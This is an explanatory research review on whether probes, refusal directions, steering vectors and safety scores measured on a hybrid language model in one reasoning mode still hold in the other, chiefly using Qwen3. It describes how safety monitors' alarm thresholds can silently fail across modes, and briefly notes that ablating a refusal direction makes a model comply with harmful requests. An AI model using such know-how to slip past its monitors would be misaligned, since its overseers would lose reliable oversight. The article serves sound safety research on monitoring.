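# Do internal findings about a language model carry over between its thinking and non-thinking modes?

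## Thinking and non-thinking modes, and what it means for a finding to transfer

Many current language models can answer a question in two ways. With thinking on, the model writes a chain of thought (CoT), text in which it works through the problem, before giving its final answer. With thinking off, it answers immediately. Developers train a hybrid model to do both with a single set of weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Switching modes changes the network's input text but not its weights.

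Suppose a safety team wants to know when such a model is about to help with something dangerous. The team works with thinking off, because short answers take less compute to collect. It records the network's internal state on a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and fits a probe, a small classifier that tells the two groups apart. It also finds that the model refuses nearly all of a standard set of harmful requests. Users then run the model with thinking on, which is the default and does better on hard problems. The team hasn't tested whether the probe still picks out the right requests in that mode, or whether the refusal rate stays the same, and the fact that both modes share the same weights doesn't guarantee either. Few published studies have run the first test, which requires fitting an instrument such as a probe in one mode and applying it unchanged in the other.

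### How the switch works in Qwen3

Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba's Qwen Team released in April 2025, is a good example because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its training in some detail. The two largest models in the main line, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages after pre-training. The team first fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the 235B model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. After these two stages, the models reasoned before answering. In the third stage, Thinking Mode Fusion, the team fine-tuned them on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. The fourth stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task and rewarded the models for, among other things, using the requested mode.

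The model learns to switch modes from fine-tuning examples. In the non-thinking examples, the user's message ends with a short "no think" flag, and the assistant's turn opens with an empty pair of reasoning tags, followed directly by the answer. In the thinking examples, the tags enclose real reasoning, and the user's message has either a flag for thinking or no flag, since thinking is the default. A developer can turn thinking off by setting one parameter, which makes the chat template (the code that wraps a user's message in the format the model expects) supply the empty block. The mode marker is the tokens that indicate which mode to use. Because fine-tuning paired the empty block with an immediate answer, the model usually answers immediately, but reasoning can still leak into the answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) is named after this tendency.

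There are also settings between the two modes. Qwen3 users can cap the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens, and when the model reaches the cap, the software inserts a sentence telling it to answer now. According to the Qwen Team, the model became able to answer from unfinished reasoning without being explicitly trained to do so.

The fusion data did not pair the same questions with and without reasoning. The thinking examples reused the first-stage queries (mathematics, code, logic, science), with answers that the model had generated and the team had filtered. The non-thinking examples covered a wider range of tasks, including code, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing and role-play. Mode was therefore partly correlated with subject matter in training, so an internal difference between the modes could in principle reflect subject matter as well as mode.

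The smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, and the 30B mixture-of-experts model skipped the four stages and learned by distillation. They first learned to imitate the larger models' responses in both modes. Then they generated their own responses in one mode or the other, and training moved their token probabilities closer to those of a larger Qwen3 model. The resulting models can use both modes, but fusion training affected them only through the larger models they learned from. An explanation that attributes an internal difference to fusion training therefore applies only indirectly to an 8B model.

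Later fine-tuning can make a model's non-thinking mode behave more like its thinking mode. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which a copy of the model with thinking on scores each token that the thinking-off model writes, and the thinking-off model trains to match those scores. The scoring copy also sees a reference solution, which was meant to produce the gains but barely changed the scores. The gains came mostly from thinking-mode behaviour passing into the thinking-off model. Thinking off may therefore be a different condition in a fine-tuned checkpoint than in the released model, even when the prompt is identical.

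### Four things that pass for "no reasoning"

The trained non-thinking mode just described gives the cleanest comparison: one set of weights, two settings, and training for both.

Forced suppression also keeps the weights fixed, but it makes a model trained only to reason skip the reasoning. The method in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) prefills the thinking block with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and closes it, so the model has to go on to the solution. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) applied this to QwQ-32B and Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, neither of which had any post-training for a non-reasoning mode. In the templates that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) prints for the two conditions, the prompts are identical until the thinking block opens. However, the model's reasoning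 training never produced this kind of input, so any unusual activations may be due to the unfamiliar input as much as the missing reasoning.

*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and video, compares the official setting for turning thinking off with a thinking prompt followed by an empty thought. For the Qwen3.5 models, the two prompts are identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, the thinking prompt has an extra line that sets the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma it has a thinking flag. The models whose prompts differ were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought than with the official off setting, although they produced no reasoning tokens in either condition. The extra line or flag was enough to change the score, even in hybrid models trained for the off setting. A study that suppresses reasoning by hand should therefore check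 that its prompt matches the official one before calling the result "non-thinking mode".

A low effort setting differs from a non-thinking mode. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) sorts reasoning controls into on/off switches (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5), tiers of effort (gpt-oss-20B) and numeric token budgets (Seed-OSS-36B). Lowering the effort shortens the reasoning without changing the weights, but how much reasoning remains depends on the request. According to AWS's documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, Claude may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower effort. Results from a test set run at low effort can therefore mix reasoned and direct answers, with the direct ones mostly on easier problems, so a gap between low and high effort doesn't measure the gap between non-thinking and thinking. Labels in the literature can obscure this distinction. *HRBench* reports a "No-Think"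 result for gpt-oss-20B, even though it classes that model as having only high, medium and low effort.

A separately trained instruct model also has different weights from its thinking counterpart. Qwen is the standard example. In July 2025, three months after launching its hybrids, the team wrote, "We decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode," and said that training the two models separately would give the best quality (statement reproduced by the cloud provider Nebius, 2025). The blogger Simon Willison, in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal. The resulting models, which Qwen groups under the name Qwen3-2507, come in Instruct and Thinking versions. Comparing the two is reasonable, and may well be the comparison a buyer cares about, but it isn't evidence about transfer between modes, because any difference could come from the separate training as easily as from the presence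 of a chain of thought.

### Which current models are hybrids

Qwen's reversal did not last. Qwen3.5 has an on/off switch for thinking, and according to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, thinking is on by default and can be turned off for each request. Among other companies' models in late 2026, some let users turn thinking off and others don't, and this varies more by model size than by company. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation; OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1; and Google Cloud's documentation for the somewhat older Gemini 3 generation.

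| Developer | Users can turn thinking off | Users cannot turn thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (at high effort or below); Claude Sonnet 5.5 (only the thinking before the response, at high effort or below) | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemma 4 12B and 26B-A4B (in *S1Arena-MM*) | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (per Google Cloud) |
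| Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B; the hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |

The last row is uncertain because Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as "based on" the open 2.4T model, with non-thinking support among the added features, which doesn't establish whether the two models use the same weights. There is a similar uncertainty with every closed model that lets users turn thinking off, since outsiders can see the setting but can't check whether the same network runs in both modes.

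An outside evaluator therefore cannot hold the request fixed and vary only the mode on the strongest closed models. The question still matters for these models, because Anthropic's models with adaptive thinking sometimes skip the thinking block on simple requests, so users still receive direct answers. Open hybrids such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4 allow the controlled comparison and also let researchers record activations, so they are the natural place to look for evidence.

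An evaluation script carried over from one model version to the next can change modes without anyone noticing, because the default may differ. A request that leaves the thinking field blank runs Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking off and Claude Opus 5 with thinking on. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for OpenAI models, lists GPT-5.1 as defaulting to no reasoning, whereas every earlier model defaulted to medium effort and had no option to turn reasoning off. With Claude, the mode can also change within a single run. If a developer changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the interface disables thinking for that request without raising an error. Anthropic advises checking the response for thinking blocks, and evaluators would do well to log both the mode they requested and the mode that ran.

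### What researchers read inside the model, and what they change

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to it. This vector is called the residual stream. In Qwen3.8-27B it has 5,120 entries and passes through 64 layers. Its values on a particular input are called activations, and a researcher who records them has to choose a layer and a token.

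The choice of reading position, the token at which a probe is applied, matters more than usual when comparing modes. Thinking mode has reasoning tokens that non-thinking mode lacks. Both modes have a start of the answer, but it comes right after the prompt in non-thinking mode and may come after thousands of reasoning tokens in thinking mode. A description such as "the same probe in the other mode" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reading position.

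A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from an activation. The usual linear version computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To use the probe as an alarm, a developer picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it.

A difference-in-means direction needs no training at all. Take two contrasting sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, and subtract the average activations:

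$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

If $A$ holds harmful requests (or ones the model refuses) and $B$ holds harmless ones (or ones it answers), then $r$ is a refusal direction. Earlier research found that a single vector of this kind could control much of a chat model's refusal behavior. If $A$ holds requests in thinking mode and $B$ holds the same requests in non-thinking mode, then $r$ is the think direction.

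Researchers can also use directions to change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. Ablation subtracts each activation's component along the direction, so that later layers cannot use it. If adding a refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model comply with harmful ones, that is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, which a probe alone cannot provide.

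The last instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of many thousands. People label these vectors, called features, by looking at the text on which they are active, so one might stand for Arabic text and another for expressions of doubt. If an SAE is trained only on activations from one mode, its dictionary may lack features that matter mainly in the other, and it may approximate the other mode's activations poorly.

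### Four senses of transfer

The claim that a probe for harmful requests "works in both modes" could mean any of the first three items below. A claim about steering would require the fourth.

1. Decodability. A researcher fits a new probe in the second mode, and it works. The property is still there to be read.
2. Ranking. The old probe, applied unchanged, still scores positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.
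3. Threshold. The old probe with its old alarm threshold still misses the same share of harmful requests and raises the same share of false alarms.
4. Intervention. Adding or removing the same direction, at the same strength, still changes behaviour in the same way.

Decodability is the weakest of these and the easiest to overinterpret. A reused probe that ranks well shows that the property is decodable, but decodability doesn't show that a reused probe will rank well, because a refitted probe may use a completely different direction from the original.

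After a switch between modes, a probe can still rank requests correctly even though its threshold no longer works. Suppose that switching modes moved every activation by one fixed vector $\delta$. The raw score $w \cdot h + b$ would then change by $w \cdot \delta$ for every request, leaving the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. But if harmful requests used to score around +2 and harmless ones around −2, with the alarm set at 0, a shift of −3 would move them to −1 and −5. The alarm would never go off, despite a perfect AUROC. The think direction is the average of such shifts, so a team with a probe can take the dot product of $w$ with the think direction to get a quick estimate of how far its scores have moved relative to the threshold. Real shifts will differ from request to request, which can change the ranking too. A paper that reports only AUROC has not tested the threshold, which is what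 matters for a deployed monitor.

Whether an intervention transfers is largely a separate question from whether a probe does. A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, such as the vocabulary of dangerous chemistry, which may have no effect on whether the model refuses. Such a probe could rank examples perfectly in both modes even if steering along its direction did nothing in either. A researcher who tuned the steering strength on short direct answers also has to choose, in thinking mode, whether to steer the reasoning, the answer or both. Adding a vector over several thousand tokens of reasoning is hardly the same intervention as adding it over fifty.

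For SAE features, transfer can also mean either that a feature is active on the same content in both modes (reading) or that turning it up has the same effect in both (intervention).

### The parallel question for a behavioural score

A safety test that uses only outputs has no instrument to refit, so its results transfer if the score in one mode predicts the score in the other. Capability results suggest that how well it does so depends heavily on what the test measures. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 235B model's score on the AIME'24 mathematics test is 85.7 with thinking and 40.1 without. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the scores are 83.4 and 83.2, and on Arena-Hard, which rates responses to open-ended requests, the non-thinking mode scores slightly higher. The instruction-following gap doesn't predict the mathematics gap, and it would be rash to infer the gap in refusals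 from either.

A success rate can also hide changes in how a model fails. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models with different information have to coordinate their actions on a simulated bomb, ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 episodes at three settings. The success rate was 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Between off and capped, episodes ending in a timeout fell from 75 to 41, but those ending in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. An evaluator who counted successes would conclude that capped thinking helped, while one who counted harmful mistakes, as safety scores often do, would conclude that it hurt slightly.

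Behavioural comparisons are also confounded by sampling settings, because developers recommend different ones for each mode. For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen advises a temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each token) of 1.0 with thinking and 0.7 without, plus a penalty on repeated content that applies only without thinking. The Qwen Team also used different settings for each mode in its Qwen3 evaluations, and for one coding benchmark it changed the wording of the prompt as well. These choices are sensible for getting the best out of each mode, but the gap between two such scores mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of the settings. A probe that reads at the end of the prompt avoids the sampling part of this problem, because the model has not yet generated anything.

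## What shared weights guarantee, and where the modes can diverge

Because the two modes share weights, they differ only in their input, and only from a certain token onward. The architecture alone guarantees that findings carry over for all earlier tokens. From that token on, we can use theory to list the ways the modes might diverge, but not to predict how large the differences are.

### Identical activations before the mode marker

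Nearly all current language models use causal attention, which means that when a layer updates a token's residual stream, it can draw on that token and earlier ones but never on later ones. The other parts of a layer work on one token at a time. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where the weights fix the function $F_\ell$.

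Suppose a thinking prompt and a non-thinking prompt agree on their first $t$ tokens. At layer 0, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the two runs match through position $t$. If the runs match through position $t$ at layer $\ell$, then for every $i \le t$ the function $F_\ell$ receives the same inputs in both runs and returns the same output, so they also match at layer $\ell+1$. By induction, the activations at every layer are identical in the two modes before the first differing token.

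Software that serves language models relies on this property to save computation. Feil and Lipp (2026) give the same induction in *RadixMLP* and use it to avoid repeating calculations for prompts with a common beginning, which made Qwen3-8B up to five times faster on synthetic batches. They warn that the reuse is valid only for tokens with an identical history, which excludes the same word at the same position after a different beginning.

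A probe that reads a token before the mode marker therefore gives the same score in both modes, with the same AUROC and the same false alarms at any threshold. This would also be true of a network with random weights, so we learn nothing about the model from it. If a paper reported an AUROC of 0.95 in each mode at such a position, the two figures would amount to one measurement.

However, a probe's labels may change with the mode if they describe what the model will do, such as whether it will comply, rather than the request itself, such as whether it is harmful. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 models in both modes on IFEval, an instruction-following test. On the 8B model, 11.6% of the prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. If a probe on the request predicted pass or fail perfectly in one mode, it would make the same predictions in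 the other, where 11.6% of the labels were different, so its accuracy there would be exactly 88.4%.

In practice, "identical" means identical up to rounding, since a longer prompt can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. With common 16-bit arithmetic this matters little. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (Patel, Jain and Bhalla, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base's predictions from a full text with its predictions from only the text up to that point, and the most likely next token differed 0.015% of the time. With a stock 8-bit attention method it differed 0.416% of the time, and part of that difference arises because later tokens affect earlier predictions, which violates causality. The method stores numbers from 32 consecutive tokens with one shared scale, so a large value at a later token makes the rounding of earlier ones coarser. In an example the paper constructs, a small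 value rounds to zero because of a token that the attention mask hides. On such a system, the mode marker could slightly change the model's computations at the few dozen tokens just before it. Any larger difference before the marker suggests a bug, or two prompts that differ earlier than intended.

### Where the marker sits

How much the guarantee covers depends on the chat template, and model families differ a good deal.

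When a developer turns off Qwen3's thinking with a parameter, the empty thinking block comes after the user's whole request, so the request's activations are the same in both modes. Thinking can also be switched with a written flag, which, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, can go in the user's message or in the system message before it. A flag at the end of the user's message doesn't change the activations of the request before it, but a flag in the system message can affect every token of the request. Two studies of "Qwen3 with thinking off" may therefore differ in whether the request's activations are guaranteed to match those in thinking mode.

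For Gemma 4, the templates in Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma* turn thinking on by adding a system turn containing the marker before the user's turn. When thinking is off, the larger models also get an empty thought channel at the end of the prompt. The two prompts share only their first token or two, so the guarantee covers none of the user's request.

Two of NVIDIA's models switch modes differently. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) appends a flag to each user message and omits the empty thinking block, because its developers found that explicit flags switched modes more reliably. Nemotron Nano 4B takes an instruction in the system prompt, according to *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models*, an anonymous conference submission that also gives the template for Qwen3.5-4B.

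| Model and control | Where the two prompts first differ | Part of the request with identical activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, template parameter | After the assistant tag | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, template parameter | Just inside the thinking block | All |
| Qwen3, flag ending the user message | At the flag | Everything before the flag |
| Nemotron-Cascade | At the flag in the user message | Everything before the flag |
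| Qwen3, flag in the system message | Before the request | None |
| Nemotron Nano 4B | In the system prompt | None |
| Gemma 4 | At the first turn | None |

The same rule applies to improvised ways of suppressing reasoning. One condition in *Thinking Inertia* adds an instruction to answer without reasoning, so the prompts diverge where that instruction appears. Another starts the model's answer with "The answer is" and an open box, which leaves the prompt unchanged. Templates also change between releases, so anyone moving an experiment to a new model, such as the Qwen 4 family introduced on December 4 in *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), should print both prompts and compare them token by token.

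Marker placement also affects how to interpret activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another and observes what changes. *Local Residual Controllers* copied activations at two prompt positions from one mode to the other. Patching the last two positions shifted the model's next-token predictions toward the other mode on every prompt, for both Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron Nano 4B. Patching two positions elsewhere in the prompt had no such effect. Qwen3.5 could not have shown an effect there, because its activations at those positions were already identical in both modes. The null result is informative for Nemotron, since its marker comes first and could have changed activations anywhere in the request.

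The layers from which the patch worked fully also fit the theory. On Qwen3.5, where the last tokens of the prompt differ between modes, these were layer 0 in one direction and layer 3 in the other. Nemotron's prompts end with the same tokens in both modes, so attention has to carry information about the mode forward from the system prompt, and the patch worked fully only from layers 12 and 16.

The causal argument also casts doubt on a patching result from Senthil Kumar, who took IFEval constraints that Qwen3 met in only one mode and copied prompt activations from the passing run into the failing one. Depending on model size, the patches repaired on average 32–58% of failures on "precision" constraints, such as using no commas, and 14–40% on "planning" constraints, such as hitting a word count. But the non-thinking prompt only adds an empty block at the end, and the patches stopped at the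 length of the shorter prompt, so they replaced activations with near-identical copies and should have repaired nothing.

Rounding noise is a plausible explanation. A tiny numerical change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. That would explain why patching attention and patching the MLP, the other main component, gave rates within 1.2 points of each other. It might also explain why precision failures recovered more often, since those runs had thinking on and produced more text in which small differences could grow. Another possibility is a side effect of the patching code. Patching in activations from a second run in the same mode would show how many failures noise repairs by itself.

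### What can differ after the marker

The marker itself is the smallest difference between the modes. Every later token can attend to it, but how strongly a token does so depends on the token's own content. The effect of the mode switch can therefore vary from one request to the next, rather than adding one fixed vector to all the activations.

The model's own reasoning may be a much larger difference. When a thinking model starts its answer, the context may already include a sentence such as "this request is dangerous and I should decline". A probe applied at that point could pick up the written conclusion, which might make the property it measures easier to read than it is without reasoning. A long discussion of something else could make it harder to read. Random sampling also makes the reasoning vary between runs, so the same request produces different activations at the start of the answer.

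Longer conversations add to the difference between the two modes' contexts. Google tells developers to remove Gemma's thoughts from earlier turns but to keep them between function calls within a turn, so an agent that uses tools builds up reasoning in its context. Even with the thoughts removed, the earlier answers were generated in one mode or the other, so from the second turn on, the two modes have the same history only if the evaluator supplies it.

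The same named reading position can refer to different points in the two modes. On Qwen3.5-4B, "the last token of the prompt" is a line break inside an open thinking block in thinking mode, and the blank line after a closed block in non-thinking mode. *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models* found that the model's most likely next words were "Thinking" or "Here" at the first position and answer openers such as "To" and "Let" at the second. A probe at the last prompt token therefore reads the start of the reasoning in thinking mode and the start of the answer in non-thinking mode. The last token of the request is a closer match between modes, but in Qwen its activations are the same by construction. When thinking is on, an average over all generated tokens is mostly an average over reasoning. If a study reads at only one of these places, its results can't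 show whether a failure to carry over comes from the mode marker, the reasoning or the mismatch in position.

A steering vector also acts many more times when a model reasons. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked Qwen to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output. A vector added at every generated token would have acted about 25,500 times, roughly eight times as often as on the output alone. Each steered token stays in the context and influences later tokens.

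A small risk at each token adds up over a long output. Suppose a given steering strength derails the text with probability 0.1% at each token, independently. The chance of derailment is then about 5% over 50 tokens and above 99% over 5,000. Real errors aren't independent, and a reasoning model sometimes corrects itself, but a strength that looks safe on short answers could be far too high for long reasoning. *Local Residual Controllers* likewise treats control over many generated tokens as a separate problem from control at the end of the prompt.

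### A shift and a rotation in numbers

A uniform shift in scores leaves a probe's AUROC intact but upsets its threshold. An example with made-up numbers shows by how much, and how a rotation differs. Suppose that in non-thinking mode, the probe's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. For two such classes a distance $d$ apart,

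$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent scores has variance 2. With $d = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and catches 64% of harmful requests.

If thinking mode raises every score by 1, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but the mean score for harmless requests becomes 1, and 26% of them exceed the threshold. If thinking mode instead lowers every score by 1, the probe catches only 26% of harmful requests.

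Alternatively, suppose the average score of harmless requests stays the same but the direction that separates the classes rotates by 60 degrees. The old probe measures only the part of the separation along its own direction, which is $2\cos 60° = 1$, so its AUROC falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$. Sampled reasoning could also make the scores noisier, for instance by raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5.

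| Change in thinking mode | AUROC, reused probe | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Scores rise by 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Scores fall by 1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 |
| Direction turns 60° | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 0.83 | 14% | 59% | 0.83 |

Refitting the probe hides both the shift and the rotation, and the AUROC of a reused probe does not detect the shift. Applying the old threshold unchanged is the only test that reveals every problem in the table, though the false-alarm rate alone would not reveal the rotation.

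These figures are calculated for normally distributed scores and activations that vary equally in every direction, including in the case with extra noise. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the class difference turned toward a noisy direction, even a refitted probe would do worse, and the same 60-degree turn could lower the probe's performance much more or much less than it does here.

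### Why similar directions may not have similar effects

Researchers often compare directions from two modes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example above, where the direction is used for reading, the old probe's separation is multiplied by the cosine. A cosine of 0.9 would lower the AUROC only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90.

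Steering is different, because its effect depends on how later layers respond. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding a vector $v$ changes the model's tendency to refuse by about

$$\alpha \, (g \cdot v)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the list of how sensitive that tendency is to each entry of the activation. Take two directions in a plane, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.95, 0.31)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.95. If $g = (0, 1)$, steering along $v$ changes refusal and steering along $u$ does nothing, since the small part that differs is the only part that later layers use. In a residual stream with thousands of entries there is plenty of room for this to happen.

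The gradient also depends on the context, so even if both modes had the same refusal direction, later layers could respond to it differently after several thousand tokens of reasoning. If a researcher computed both directions from tokens before the marker, the cosine between them would be 1 for any model.

Low similarity between two vectors doesn't rule out a shared effect either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Braun also cites earlier work in which steering failed to generalise when the prompt changed, and switching modes changes the prompt. Establishing whether the effect carries over therefore requires steering the model in both modes.

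### Predictions

The architecture guarantees only that the two modes match before the marker. After it, training could have led them to use nearly the same directions or to share very little. Experiments can distinguish these cases, and several predictions follow from the reasoning above.

1. With the template parameter, activations on the user's request should match across modes in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, apart from rounding. In Gemma 4 they may differ, so measured distances between modes should depend partly on where the marker sits.
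2. If the marker mostly adds a fixed vector, a reused probe near the end of the prompt should keep its AUROC while its false-alarm rate moves. A fall in AUROC there would point to a rotation, extra noise or a mismatch in position.
3. If reasoning text is the main source of divergence, reused probes should do worse at the start of the answer than at the end of the prompt, and worse still after longer reasoning. A drop of similar size in both places would implicate the marker.
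4. Refitted probes should transfer at least as well as reused ones, given enough data. A large gap between them would mean that the property is still readable but along a different direction.
5. If the number of steered tokens matters, a vector tuned on direct answers should have a different effect when it acts throughout the reasoning, and steering the same number of tokens in each mode should narrow the gap. If the gap remained, the later layers would probably be responding differently to the same vector.

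## Reasoning that continues when thinking is switched off

How well a finding transfers depends partly on how different the two modes are. They differ less than their names suggest, because a hybrid model with thinking off often still works through a hard problem in the text of its answer. This is easy to see in outputs, and two studies from autumn 2026 also measured it in activations. One of them found that further training can shrink the gap between the modes by more than half.

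### Working that moves into the answer

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME24, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For comparison, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Qwen model with no thinking mode. They counted reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", in all the responses.

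| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
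| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

Turning thinking off removed at least 98% of the reflection words on every benchmark, but the answers were still 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the older model's, and in a few the model still stopped to correct itself.

The same team then used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to sort responses from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B into three groups: no reasoning, explicit reasoning inside the thinking block, and implicit reasoning, where the block is empty but the visible answer contains reasoning or reflection. GPT-OSS-20B put 92–100% of the non-thinking outputs in the implicit group, depending on the Qwen3 model and the benchmark.

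In this test, the judge labelled 92% of Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers to MATH500 as implicit reasoning, but it must have based most of those labels on worked steps rather than reflection words. The 500 answers contained only 113 reflection words in total, so at most 23% of them could have included one. Worked steps would be expected in these answers, because the one prompt that the paper prints in full asks the model to reason step by step.

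The result for the control model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is also puzzling. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same judge labelled it "no reasoning" on all three benchmarks, but a 1,729-token answer to a competition problem almost certainly includes working. The definition of implicit reasoning mentions an empty thinking block, which Qwen2.5's answers don't have, so the label may partly reflect the format. We can safely conclude that Qwen3 usually shows its working with thinking off, but the judge's labels can't show whether it does so more than an ordinary chat model.

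In a better-controlled experiment in the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 examples each: one on reasoned answers only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed model's answers on MATH500 averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflection words in total, while the direct-only model's averaged 430 tokens and contained none. The mixed model was also far more accurate, at 77.4% against 53.1%. With thinking on, it scored almost the same as the model trained only to reason (86.1% and 86.7%). Training on both modes therefore left performance in thinking mode about the same and made non-thinking mode behave more like it. On AIME24, the effect nearly vanished. The mixed model's direct answers averaged 854 tokens, against 583 for the direct-only model, and contained a single reflection word. The paper doesn't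 explain why the harder benchmark showed less leakage.

Changing the training recipe reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Training the two modes on different questions helped, as did teaching the model to reason first and adding direct answers later. Qwen3's developers also used that order. The best recipe cut the number of reflection words on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522.

Reasoning seems to continue when thinking is switched off partly because the two modes share weights. Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of the MLP weights and kept attention shared. On AIME24, a Qwen3-4B model built this way used 0.35 reflection words per answer, compared with 6.01 for an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data, and its answers were half as long. Because the MLP weights differ between modes in such a model, there is even less reason to expect a probe to carry over.

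Models labeled "Instruct" may also reason at length by default. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the separately trained models from July 2025, has no thinking mode, but it averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME24 and got 63.3% right. The hybrid Qwen3-4B got 62–68% in two runs with thinking on and 21–23% with thinking off. The Instruct model was brief on GPQA, averaging 445 tokens, but anyone who uses it as a "no reasoning" baseline on competition mathematics is comparing two reasoning models.

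### How far instructions can suppress it

If a model still writes out its reasoning in the answer when thinking is off, an evaluator might tell it not to. *Thinking Inertia* compared six conditions to test how well this works. Two are the model's own settings, thinking on and thinking off. The other four keep thinking off and add one of the following to the prompt: an instruction to think step by step, a mild request not to explain, a strict instruction to answer without any reasoning, or the opening words of the answer.

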